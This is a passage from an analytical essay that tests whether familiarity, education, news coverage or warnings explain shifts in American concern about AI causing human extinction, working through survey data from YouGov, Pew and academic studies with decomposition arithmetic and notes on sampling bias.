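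This survey doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity either. Respondents said how much human control they wanted over particular decisions, which is closer to asking who should allocate hospital beds than whether humanity can still switch AI off.

### Why calmer users prove little

Most of the evidence that familiarity lowers the worry comes from surveys that compare more and less familiar people at a single point in time. The results depend on whether researchers ask about awareness, use or knowledge.

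The evidence on use gives the most support to the idea that familiarity lowers worry. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. They asked how often people had used a writing tool such as ChatGPT, and how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes, including faked election material and kindergarten robots that look like furry kittens. On a seven-point scale, people with experience of such tools scored 0.26 points lower on concern. They also scored 0.86 points higher on support for developing AI further.

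So using AI was linked much more strongly to wanting more of it than to worrying less. The statistical model controlled for gender, education, income, party, religion and attitudes to science, but apparently not for age, although younger people use these tools more. None of the eight outcomes was extinction or loss of control, and the closest was that robots might become conscious.

In 2020, Horowitz and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults and measured their use of AI separately from their knowledge of it. They asked whether people used AI at home or at work, and whether they thought of themselves as using algorithms when a service suggested films or music. Two other questions tested whether people knew what counts as AI and machine learning. People with higher combined scores were more supportive of self-driving cars, robotic surgery and automated cyber defence.

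When the researchers examined each part of the score separately, the questions about use accounted for most of this result. People who got the test questions right were no more supportive of any of the technologies than people who got them wrong. The researchers suspected that the test was too hard, in which case it would have revealed little about who understood AI. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that understanding AI makes people comfortable with it.

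Even a large gap in worry between users and non-users doesn't show that using AI changes minds, because less worried people may take it up sooner. For example, if 400 people in a group of 1,000 are worried about AI, and 160 of them start using a chatbot along with 420 of the other 600, then 28% of users will be worried, compared with 57% of non-users. A pollster would find this gap even though nobody had changed their mind, and 40% of the whole group would still be worried.

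The same problem affects another of Horowitz and colleagues' findings. Among people who had never used a ride-sharing app, 42% supported self-driving cars, compared with more than 60% of people who had. The researchers suggest that people who already let a stranger drive them find it easier to let a computer do it. That may be right, but people who like trying new services would probably be early to accept both ride-sharing and self-driving cars.

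To settle whether familiarity lowers worry, researchers could recruit people who don't use AI, ask a random half of them to use a chatbot every day for two months, and then ask everyone how much they worry about losing control of AI. Because chance would decide who used the chatbot, the two halves should differ only in their experience of it.

Without an experiment, comparing changes in AI use and worry is better than comparing their levels. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers both people's use of AI and the effects they expect it to have on society, in six countries that the institute had also surveyed a year earlier. If using AI calms people, expectations should have improved most where use grew most. Six countries are too few for a firm answer, but such a pattern would be harder to explain by worried people's reluctance to use AI.

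### Splitting a change into its parts

When familiarity grows in a whole population, a standard formula shows how much of a change in worry could come from people moving into a calmer group. Suppose a survey divides people by how much they have heard about AI. For each group, *s* is its share of the population and *y* is the share of its members who are worried. Then:

change in total = sum of (average *s* × change in *y*) + sum of (average *y* × change in *s*)

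Each average is the midpoint between the values in the two surveys. The first sum is the within-group change, and the second is the composition effect. If hearing more about AI only moved people from a nervous group to a calm one, the first sum would be zero and the second would be negative.

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* provides figures for this calculation. It compares a survey of 11,201 adults in the summer of 2023 with one from December 2022. About a quarter of adults had heard a lot about AI in December 2022, according to Pew's *Just 15% of Americans are more excited than concerned* (2023).

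| Heard about AI | Share of adults, December 2022 | Share of adults, August 2023 | More concerned than excited, December 2022 | More concerned than excited, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 26% | 33% | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 63% | 56% | 39% | 58% |

(The 63% assumes that everyone who joined the first group came from the second.)

Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot. They made up 29.5% of adults on average, so this added 4.7 points to the overall increase. Concern rose by 19 points among people who had heard a little, which added 11.3 points. Together, the changes within these two groups added 16 points.

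The composition effect is much smaller. The growth of the first group added 2.7 points to overall concern (7% of 39), and the shrinking of the second removed 3.4 points (7% of 48.5). Together, these changes lowered concern by about 0.7 points, or just over half a point using the December levels of concern instead of the averages.

These effects add up to 15.3 points, while Pew's total rose by 14. The difference comes from rounding and from the roughly one in ten adults who had heard nothing about AI. The assumption about where the newcomers came from has little effect on the result. Even if they had left a group 20 points more concerned than the one they joined, their move would have lowered the total by only 1.4 points.

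In December 2022, people who had heard a lot about AI were eight points less concerned about it than people who had heard less. Awareness later grew, which might have been expected to lower overall concern, but concern rose so much in both groups that any calming effect of awareness was invisible in the total.

The newcomers could also have brought their concern with them into the better-informed group. But even if 58% of them were concerned, the same share as in the group they had left, and nobody moved in the other direction, concern still rose from 31% to 44% among people who had already heard a lot about AI in 2022.

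The formula can't show why views changed within a group. Familiarity might even be part of the reason. Someone who had heard "a lot" about AI in December had probably heard far more by August, and some of it may have been frightening. Pew's question also measures general unease, which was rising in those months, while the familiarity hypothesis is mainly meant to explain the later fall in fear of extinction.

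By the same arithmetic, growing familiarity could explain about 1.5 points of YouGov's later ten-point fall. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose 14 points from August 2023, to 47% by 2025. The estimate assumes that this group stayed 11 points less concerned than people who had heard a little, as in August 2023.

YouGov found that the share of Americans who had ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% that December. Over the same nine months, concern about extinction fell from 39% to 36%, which may have been chance. For the new users, eight percent of Americans, to account for the whole fall, concern among them would have had to drop by nearly 38 points, meaning that almost all the worried ones stopped worrying.

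People who already used AI may also have grown calmer, so the whole period from April 2023 gives a fairer test. For familiarity to explain the overall fall, concern would have to drop by an average of 17 points among the 59% who used AI tools at the end, even if nobody had used them at the start. A drop that large is possible, but Palm and colleagues found a difference of only a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

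The recovery in concern is even harder to explain by familiarity. Dreksler and colleagues describe awareness and use of AI as steadily increasing, and there is no sign that Americans became less familiar with it after 2024. Yet concern about extinction had risen by nine points by April 2026. Familiarity may have kept calming people while something else alarmed them more, but then familiarity can't explain the path of the worry on its own, and the rise and fall of that other factor might explain all of it.

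### Knowing more and fearing more

Pew found that better-informed people were less uneasy about AI, but YouGov found the opposite when it asked about human extinction. In December 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Nanji reports that the figure was 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

According to YouGov, this group made up 12% of the public, or about 130 of the 1,110 respondents, so its figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. Among everyone else, 34% must have been concerned, a gap of 15 points. If the two groups were equally concerned, a gap that large in either direction would appear by chance only about one time in eighty. The gap is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because people who write about polls tend to pick out the groups that differ most.

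Part of the gap may come from age. When YouGov asked the same question about knowledge in March 2024, 20% of adults under 30 claimed to know a great deal, compared with 7% of older people. Adults under 30 therefore made up about two-fifths of those who claimed to know a great deal. In April 2023, they were also considerably more worried about extinction than older people. If that was still true in late 2024, age would account for about four of the 15 points.

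We also don't know how much these people knew about AI, since someone who has watched a lot of videos about dangerous robots may sincerely claim to know a great deal. The worry may also have come first, because people who fear a danger often read about it. So the gap doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people fear extinction, but it is evidence against the idea that this fear comes mostly from people who have barely encountered the technology.

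A change in self-rated knowledge also cannot explain why concern fell in 2024. The share of people who said they knew a great deal rose from 10% in March to 12% in December. If that group were 15 points more worried than other people, this increase would have raised total concern by 0.3 points.

The results from Pew and YouGov can both be right because they concern different feelings. A programmer who follows AI closely may be excited about what it does for her work and also believe that a later version could escape human control. Her answers would make the better-informed group look calmer in Pew's results and more frightened in YouGov's.

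*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* reports a similar split among 558 people. Those who had used AI for at least six years had less "technophobia" than those who had used it for a year or less. But they scored 0.6 points higher on "cybernetic revolt fear", the fear of machines turning against people. The researchers suggested that long exposure to AI may heighten concern about losing control.

That inference has the same flaw as the claim that using AI calms people. Anyone with six years' experience was using AI before ChatGPT existed, and they may have different jobs, interests and reading habits from people who started last year. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience reduces every kind of fear.

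Horowitz and colleagues found that familiarity with AI went with support for its use in cars, surgery and cyber defence, but their combined familiarity score showed no such relationship for autonomous weapons. Weapons are the most threatening of the four uses, and the researchers noted that automating them raises fears of an uncontrollable technology. However, when the researchers looked only at the question about using AI at home or at work, people who did so were somewhat more supportive of the weapons.

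The researchers also concluded that familiarity "cut both ways" in another sense. People were less willing to use most of the technologies themselves than to support them in general, and they seemed more reluctant to hand over tasks they were used to doing. An experienced driver, for example, may trust a surgical robot more than a car without a steering wheel. The survey predates ChatGPT and measured support for AI and willingness to use it, so it can only suggest how familiarity affects fear.

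Other evidence also suggests that the link between familiarity and worry depends on the danger in question. TU Darmstadt's *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 people. The researchers found that fear depended on how far a person's work could be digitalised, and the people who understood AI best may also have had the jobs it could most easily take over.

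*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) provides more support for the hypothesis. Members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to agree that systems with subjective experience, meaning some capacity to feel, would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. But this question compares two kinds of AI, and someone who disagrees could consider both equally dangerous. There was no such association among AI researchers, for whom extra chatbot use presumably makes less difference.

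### Waiting for the novelty to wear off

If people fear AI because it is new, their opinion of it should improve with time, even if they never use it. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, using two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of American adults. The surveys had 1,555 respondents in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025, all from the same probability panel.

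Respondents rated AI science and scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 items, such as whether the scientists were trustworthy and whether their work benefited people like the respondent. Higher scores meant a better opinion. AI scored lowest on unintended consequences, with 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.93 and 2.85 for scientists in general.

The researchers found no significant improvement across all 13 items combined, although more Americans were using AI. They concluded that the negative views were more than a passing panic about something new.

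The individual scores give the novelty explanation slightly more support. Twelve of the 13 rose, and the average change across all 13 was an increase of about 0.06 points. Only the rise in personal benefit, from 3.15 to 3.34, was clearly beyond chance, at nearly four standard errors. The one score that fell was the scientists' trustworthiness, from 2.99 to 2.97. People apparently found AI more useful without trusting the scientists behind it any more than before, which is roughly what one would expect if they had spent the year using chatbots.

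A year may also be too short for this test, or the test may have started too late. ChatGPT was already 15 months old in February 2024, and YouGov's figures suggest that fear of extinction had begun to fall by then. If most of the novelty wore off in 2023, the Annenberg surveys would have missed the effect of that change. The surveys also don't directly measure fear of AI, because a person can trust AI scientists and still doubt that anyone will be able to control what they build.

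### Following the same people

A panel survey that measures both AI use and fear of AI can avoid much of the problem that people who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't, because researchers can compare each person with their own earlier answers. Suppose Maria goes from using a chatbot once a month to using it daily, and her fear drops more than that of people whose habits stayed the same. Her cautious temperament and her degree can't explain the drop, because neither has changed.

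The order of events matters too, since Maria may have started using the chatbot more because she was no longer afraid of it. With several survey waves, researchers can check whether use rose before fear fell or after.

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, ran a panel with this design in the United States. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues list six waves, two months apart, from September 2024 to July 2025 in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*. This period is useful because it includes YouGov's lowest reading and most of the recovery.

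However, none of the published results bears on fear of losing control. The researchers have concentrated on trust, how close people feel to AI, and what they are willing to delegate to it. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes testing whether people who come to find their favourite AI more useful or less creepy trust it more in the next wave. Someone who finds a chatbot less creepy may well become less afraid of AI in general, but that would need a separate test.

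IWM's January 2025 questionnaire, *AI Trends Wave3 Survey*, contains some of the necessary questions. Participants reported how often they used AI and how concerned they felt when they thought about it, took a true-or-false test about how it works, and rated their agreement with "I am afraid of AI". No question mentioned human extinction or humanity losing control, so even a clear fall in fear could reflect less worry about jobs or privacy.

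The survey also excluded anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it in the next few months. That made sense for a study of how people use AI, but these may be the people most afraid of it. If being pushed to use AI at work would have calmed them, this panel couldn't show it.

The other difficulty is that many participants dropped out. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) lists 1,007 participants in the first wave, then 768, 658, 611, 564 and 514 in the next five. Ehrhardt's analysis has only 434 in the last wave, perhaps because he excluded some answers. The people who stayed were on average slightly older and less educated than the original group.

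When half of a panel drops out, the share of people who are afraid can fall even if nobody has become less afraid. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people are afraid of AI at the start, and frightened people are more likely to tire of answering questions about it. If 240 of them drop out, along with 250 of the others, then 160 of the remaining 510 are afraid, and the share has fallen from 40% to 31%. Comparing only the people who answered both the first and the last wave removes this error, but their experience may still differ from that of the people who left.

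## Testing whether education lowers the worry

Anyone who claims that education lowers worry about AI needs to say what kind of education they mean, because different kinds could have different effects. A degree in any subject tends to lead to a better-paid job, which may make a new technology look like an opportunity. Students on a master's course in machine learning find out how AI systems work and how often they fail. An evening lecture on how AI might escape human control gives its audience reasons to be afraid.

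### Graduates and everyone else

People with more schooling are usually more comfortable with AI in general. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found across 25 countries that people with less education were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. In the United States, Pew Research Center found in 2023 that better-educated people tended to be more positive about AI's impact in many areas. In its research on American workers, Pew found that those with a postgraduate degree were less concerned about how AI would affect their job prospects.

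Graduates also differ from other people in age, income and where they live. In the summer 2024 wave of the British government's tracker survey, the former Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation used regression models to allow for some of these differences. One model in effect compares graduates with non-graduates of the same age, gender, region, ethnicity, social grade and self-rated ability to explain what AI is. Non-graduates' odds of expecting AI to have a positive effect on society were 0.72 times the odds for graduates. For example, if 48 in 100 graduates expected a positive effect, about 40 in 100 otherwise similar non-graduates would.

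Non-graduates were also less hopeful about AI's effect on themselves (0.65 times the odds), on job opportunities (0.81) and on the trustworthiness of online news (0.76). Being unable to explain AI made a larger difference than lacking a degree, with odds ratios of 0.58 for society and 0.50 for personal effects.

The researchers acknowledge that regressions like these don't establish cause and effect. The regressions also measure fear poorly, because they only separate people who expect a positive effect from everyone else. Someone who expects AI to make no difference is counted the same as someone who expects it to kill everyone.

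YouGov's survey of April 2026 shows why this matters. In that survey, 42% of people with a college degree expected AI's effects on society to be positive, compared with 25% of people without one. Their answers about extinction were much closer together:

| Concern that AI will end the human race | No degree | College degree |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 20% | 14% |
| Somewhat concerned | 26% | 29% |
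| Not very concerned | 19% | 27% |
| Not at all concerned | 13% | 21% |
| Not sure | 22% | 10% |
| Respondents | 711 | 387 |

Among non-graduates, 46% were concerned, compared with 43% of graduates, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. However, 48% of graduates said they were not concerned, compared with 32% of non-graduates, and that gap is about four times its standard error. The second gap is larger because non-graduates were much more likely to be unsure.

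The true gap in worry depends on how the unsure people feel. Among those who gave an opinion, 59% of non-graduates and 47% of graduates were concerned, a gap of 12 points. If we count the unsure as unworried, graduates were 3 points less concerned than non-graduates.

Some of that gap may come from income rather than education. Among people with household incomes below $50,000, 49% were concerned about extinction, compared with 43% of those with household incomes of $100,000 or more. YouGov didn't publish figures for degree and income together, so we can't tell whether graduates are less concerned than non-graduates with similar incomes.

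Other evidence suggests that education is a very weak predictor of who worries. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible harms from AI. The researchers averaged each person's ratings into an overall level of concern, then tried to predict it from twelve traits, including age, gender, education, income, politics, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI.

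Together, the twelve traits explained 8% of the variation in concern. Some of that is probably chance, since twelve irrelevant traits would appear to explain about 3% in a sample this small. Guesses of each participant's concern based on the traits would typically be off by only about 4% less than guessing the average for everybody. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned, but neither education nor knowledge of AI made a clear difference.

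The 16 harms range from low-quality AI content to weaponised drones, so the average measures general unease better than fear of losing control. But the researchers also examined each harm separately and found no noticeable link between education and concern about superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything) or about humans ceding more and more control to AI.

### How much schooling could change the total

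If graduates are 10 points less worried than other people, which is near the top of the range in YouGov's survey, a one-point rise in their share of the adult population would lower overall worry by 1% of 10 points, or 0.1 point.

The share of graduates would have had to rise from 0% to 100% in under two years to produce the ten-point fall in YouGov's figures after April 2023.

Even a one-point rise is a high estimate for such a short period. Most people finish their schooling young, so the share of graduates changes mainly as younger generations replace older ones. If young people replaced 2% of the adult population each year, and degrees were 20 points more common among them than among the people they replaced, the share would rise by 0.4 points a year.

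YouGov's weighting further weakens the explanation. YouGov weighted its April 2026 survey to match demographic targets from a 2019 census survey, so graduates make up roughly the same share of the weighted results as they did of the population in 2019, however many people have earned degrees since. If it used the same targets in 2023 and 2024, a growing number of graduates could not have lowered the published figure.

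Education doesn't explain the rise in general concern about AI any better. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern since 2021 came in the first two years. Few people of that age can have gained much education in two years, and any they did gain should have lowered their concern.

Education could still have contributed if graduates reacted to events differently from everyone else. But if a third of adults are graduates, and only they became less worried after April 2023, their concern would have had to fall by 30 points to lower the overall level by ten. Their degrees also wouldn't explain the timing, since graduates already had them when they were more worried.

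### People who study and build AI

AI researchers understand the technology far better than most graduates, and few name existential risk as their main worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of 4,260 people who had written papers on AI. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, the team classed 3.4% as existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common.

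The team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people will use it. That is a reasonable reading of the whole list, but the 3% doesn't measure how many researchers worry about extinction, because each person could name only one thing.

The 3% also leaves out most answers about losing control. The team put those in separate categories, "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 8.4%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category. About the same share of answers named misinformation.

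Researchers seem more concerned when the question is about probability. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2023 survey asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this question treats researchers as forecasters and hides how varied their concerns are. The two surveys don't contradict each other, though, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction can easily be more worried about fake videos, which already exist.

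Researchers seem less worried than the public. Rethink Priorities estimated a median of 15% for American adults in June 2023, three times the researchers' figure, even though its question covered only extinction by 2100. In the University College London survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. But technical training may not be the reason. People who think AI is dangerous may avoid working on it, and only about 8% of the researchers the university's team invited took part.

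Among people with similar training, worry also varies with expectations about the future. About half of the researchers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a person, was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable. AI has advanced a great deal since the summer of 2024, so both groups might answer differently now.

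Training can also raise worry on one measure and lower it on another. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students, mostly in computer science or data science. Students in AI-related subjects were more concerned than the others when the survey named a risk, such as bias or job losses. But they saw less risk than the others did in ten practical uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, when the survey didn't mention what might go wrong. Only 23 students came from other programmes, and the survey did not ask about losing control, so this is at most a hint.

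### Knowing the research on control

People can be good at building AI systems without having read much about how to control them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew terms from machine learning and AI safety. Everyone had some knowledge of machine learning algorithms, but 58% had never come across "scalable oversight" or knew only the name. The term refers to methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans.

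Among experts who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. The statement relates unusually closely to loss of control, and in this case the more knowledgeable experts were less confident that humans would stay in control.

The gap is large but rests on few people. About 23% of the sample, or some 25 experts, knew the term, so the 15% represents about four of them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large in a single comparison, but Field tested four safety terms against nine statements, and some of those 36 comparisons were likely to show a sizeable gap by luck.

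Some of the experts were also professional safety researchers, who almost unanimously rejected the idea that we can always turn AI off. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers and none of them agreed, then about four of the other 15 did, or roughly a quarter. That is still lower than 41%, but with so few people the difference means little.

Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety research, rather than because they have read it and disagree. But some experts may have read about scalable oversight because they were already worried.

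Field's survey also included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the other was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading a short passage is also a poor test of what years of study would do.

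### An evening of arguments

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard University based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that chatbots understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

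*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports how the audience's views changed. People answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". There were 129 respondents before the event and 113 after, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

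The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but the ranges are so wide that it can only stay the same or change by a large amount. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one.

The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the arguments:

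| Had heard or read before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.)

Nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs. This is very weak evidence that the talk reassured experts, because if two people change their estimates and each is equally likely to raise or lower them, both will lower them one time in four.

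Before the talk, the groups had given similar estimates, so people who knew the arguments well were not noticeably more worried than newcomers. The simplest explanation for the difference afterward is that the talk was new to newcomers but not to experts. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who found the talk eye-opening might have rated their earlier knowledge lower as a result, and people who were unmoved might have rated theirs higher. That could create at least part of the pattern in the table.

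These results can't be generalized to the public, mainly because the audience chose to attend. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a July 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Even the newcomers were unusual among people who know little about AI risk, because they spent an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title.

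The design would be a problem even with a typical audience. The study had no comparison group, such as people who spent the same hour at a talk on another subject. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the talk annoyed them, leaving them out makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. Some of those who stayed may have given higher numbers because a speaker had just argued for them. Nobody surveyed them again a month later, so it is unclear whether the change lasted.

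A randomised test found a much smaller effect among people who hadn't come to hear about AI risk. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 200 participants read a one-sentence definition of each harm, while another 203 also read a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence warned that it could end all life on earth. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the difference may have been due to chance. Both groups read about the dangers, so the result doesn't show that learning about them has no effect. Travis M. suggests that many participants may already have had settled views.

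The Harvard talk also can't explain why concern about extinction fell after 2023, because it made people more worried. Education could explain that fall only if millions of Americans had heard arguments that reassured them. A lecture by someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might well reassure people, but the Harvard survey tested only the case for worry, with a moderator's objections.

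## Testing news, warnings and advances in AI as explanations

Familiarity with AI might explain part of the fall in fear of extinction after 2023, but it can't explain the later rise, and education levels change too slowly to explain either. News coverage changes much faster. In the spring of 2023, AI researchers and company leaders warned the public that AI could end humanity. If such warnings frighten people only temporarily, worry should fall when the warnings stop and rise when they resume.

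People may instead be reacting to AI itself. If so, worry should rise when AI visibly improves, whether or not anyone issues warnings, and fall only if progress seems to stall. Nearer harms, such as job losses and deepfakes, may also draw people's attention away from extinction. In that case, fear of extinction should fall as worry about those harms grows, and rise again as that worry fades.

### Alarming headlines in an experiment

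*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on the effect of warnings, with 10,800 participants from Prolific, a paid-study service. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI threatening humanity. Another read about harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ mainly in content.

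Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings for existential outcomes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third.

These effects are larger than they look. Answers on a five-point scale can be split into higher and lower at four points, and the difference between two averages is the sum of the differences in the share of people above each split. A rise of 0.28 therefore means that, averaged across the four splits, seven more people in every hundred gave an answer above the split. YouGov's figure for concern about extinction, which also depends on splitting the answers in two, fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024. So a burst of alarming news could plausibly move such a figure by several points, at least for a few hours.

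In the third experiment, participants also answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The headlines raised those ratings by 0.31 points, about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% on the five-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and after they corrected for testing so many, chance could explain the smaller effect.

Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read about existential risk also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, those who read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third, larger experiment found no such effect. All groups still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

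Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that warnings can change beliefs about AI, but they don't show how long the change lasts. Participants answered after reading the headlines, and nobody took part in more than one of the experiments. Measuring that would have required questioning the same people again, perhaps a week, a month and six months later.

Whether warnings can explain the American trend depends on how long their effects last. Suppose the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in AI development, raised concern, and half of the effect wore off every month. Less than 1% of it would have been left by November, so its fading could not explain the further seven-point fall in concern after that. If the effect instead halved every year, it could explain the whole ten-point fall, but only if the letter had initially raised concern by about 15 points, twice the effect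 of five headlines on people who had just read them. Later warnings could have sustained the concern for longer, but then the trend would depend on a series of events rather than on one letter.

### News that people chose to read

In experiments, participants read articles they might otherwise ignore or never see. Dubèl and colleagues studied ordinary news use in the Dutch panel they surveyed in 2023. They collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that Dutch newspapers and news sites published between January and October that year.

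To estimate how much of this coverage each person saw, the researchers multiplied the number of days a week the person used each outlet by the number of articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey. For example, someone who read a newspaper five days a week would score 100 if it had published 20 articles. They then added up these scores across outlets and made similar scores for the tone of the coverage.

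People who saw more coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among otherwise average people who hadn't heard of it, the statistical model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure would have heard of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse.

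This is evidence against the idea that people simply adopt the opinions of their newspaper. It is weaker evidence against the idea that warnings made people more worried, because the method can only detect differences between audiences. If every Dutch newspaper reported the open letter, all their readers might have become more worried, and comparing one paper's readers with another's would miss the increase. The researchers also estimated exposure from people's usual reading habits, which don't show whether anyone read a particular article.

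The panel's average answers may reflect a shared reaction. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the average was 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, 3.54 in July and August, and 3.59 in September and October. Opinion worsened around the time of the letter and had almost fully recovered by the summer. Dubèl and colleagues measured a slight improvement over time, but their model needed a previous answer from each person, so it starts from the low point in March and April. The average hardly changed between the first survey and the last.

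Some of the spring dip may be a composition effect. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered, and about 23% of those who answered in March and April had only just heard of it. These newcomers could account for the whole dip only if their ratings were more than a full point lower than everyone else's. That is a large gap on a seven-point scale, so some people who already knew about ChatGPT probably became more negative. If the letter was the reason, its effect lasted a few months at most, which is too short to explain a fall that continued in America until late 2024.

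### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Loss of control was a growing theme in the news long before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to mark the hopes and fears in each one.

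The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. AI coverage as a whole also grew sharply after 2009, so readers came across the idea much more often. Still, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years studied.

This trend is based on only 231 cases in thirty years in which readers marked loss of control, and one reader's vote was enough for a paragraph to count. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on paragraphs marked as being about military uses of AI, about a fifth did not fit. However, they found a similar rise in loss of control as a theme in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, so the trend probably wasn't limited to one newspaper.

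This history fits the rise in fear for humanity's existence that Monmouth University found between 2015 and January 2023, but doesn't show that news caused the rise. Journalists may write more about a danger because their readers already fear it, or because the technology has changed. News, warnings and advances can also be closely connected. A 2009 article, for example, described computer scientists who were "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" and were debating whether to limit research. A reader who became worried could have been reacting to the advances, to the scientists' alarm or to both.

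### Events and survey dates

If warnings or advances explain the recent trend, the concern YouGov measures should rise and fall with them. The table lists the main events beside the share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race.

| Period | Events | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; open letter calls for a pause; experts sign the extinction statement | 46% (April) |
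| November 2023 | Governments hold an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain | 43% |
| 2024 | No warning attracts comparable attention | 39% (probably March), 36% (December) |
| January–June 2025 | Forecasters publish the scenario *AI 2027* | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| July 2025–April 2026 | Press reports link chatbots to suicides | 45% (April) |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; industry leaders call for a slowdown | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

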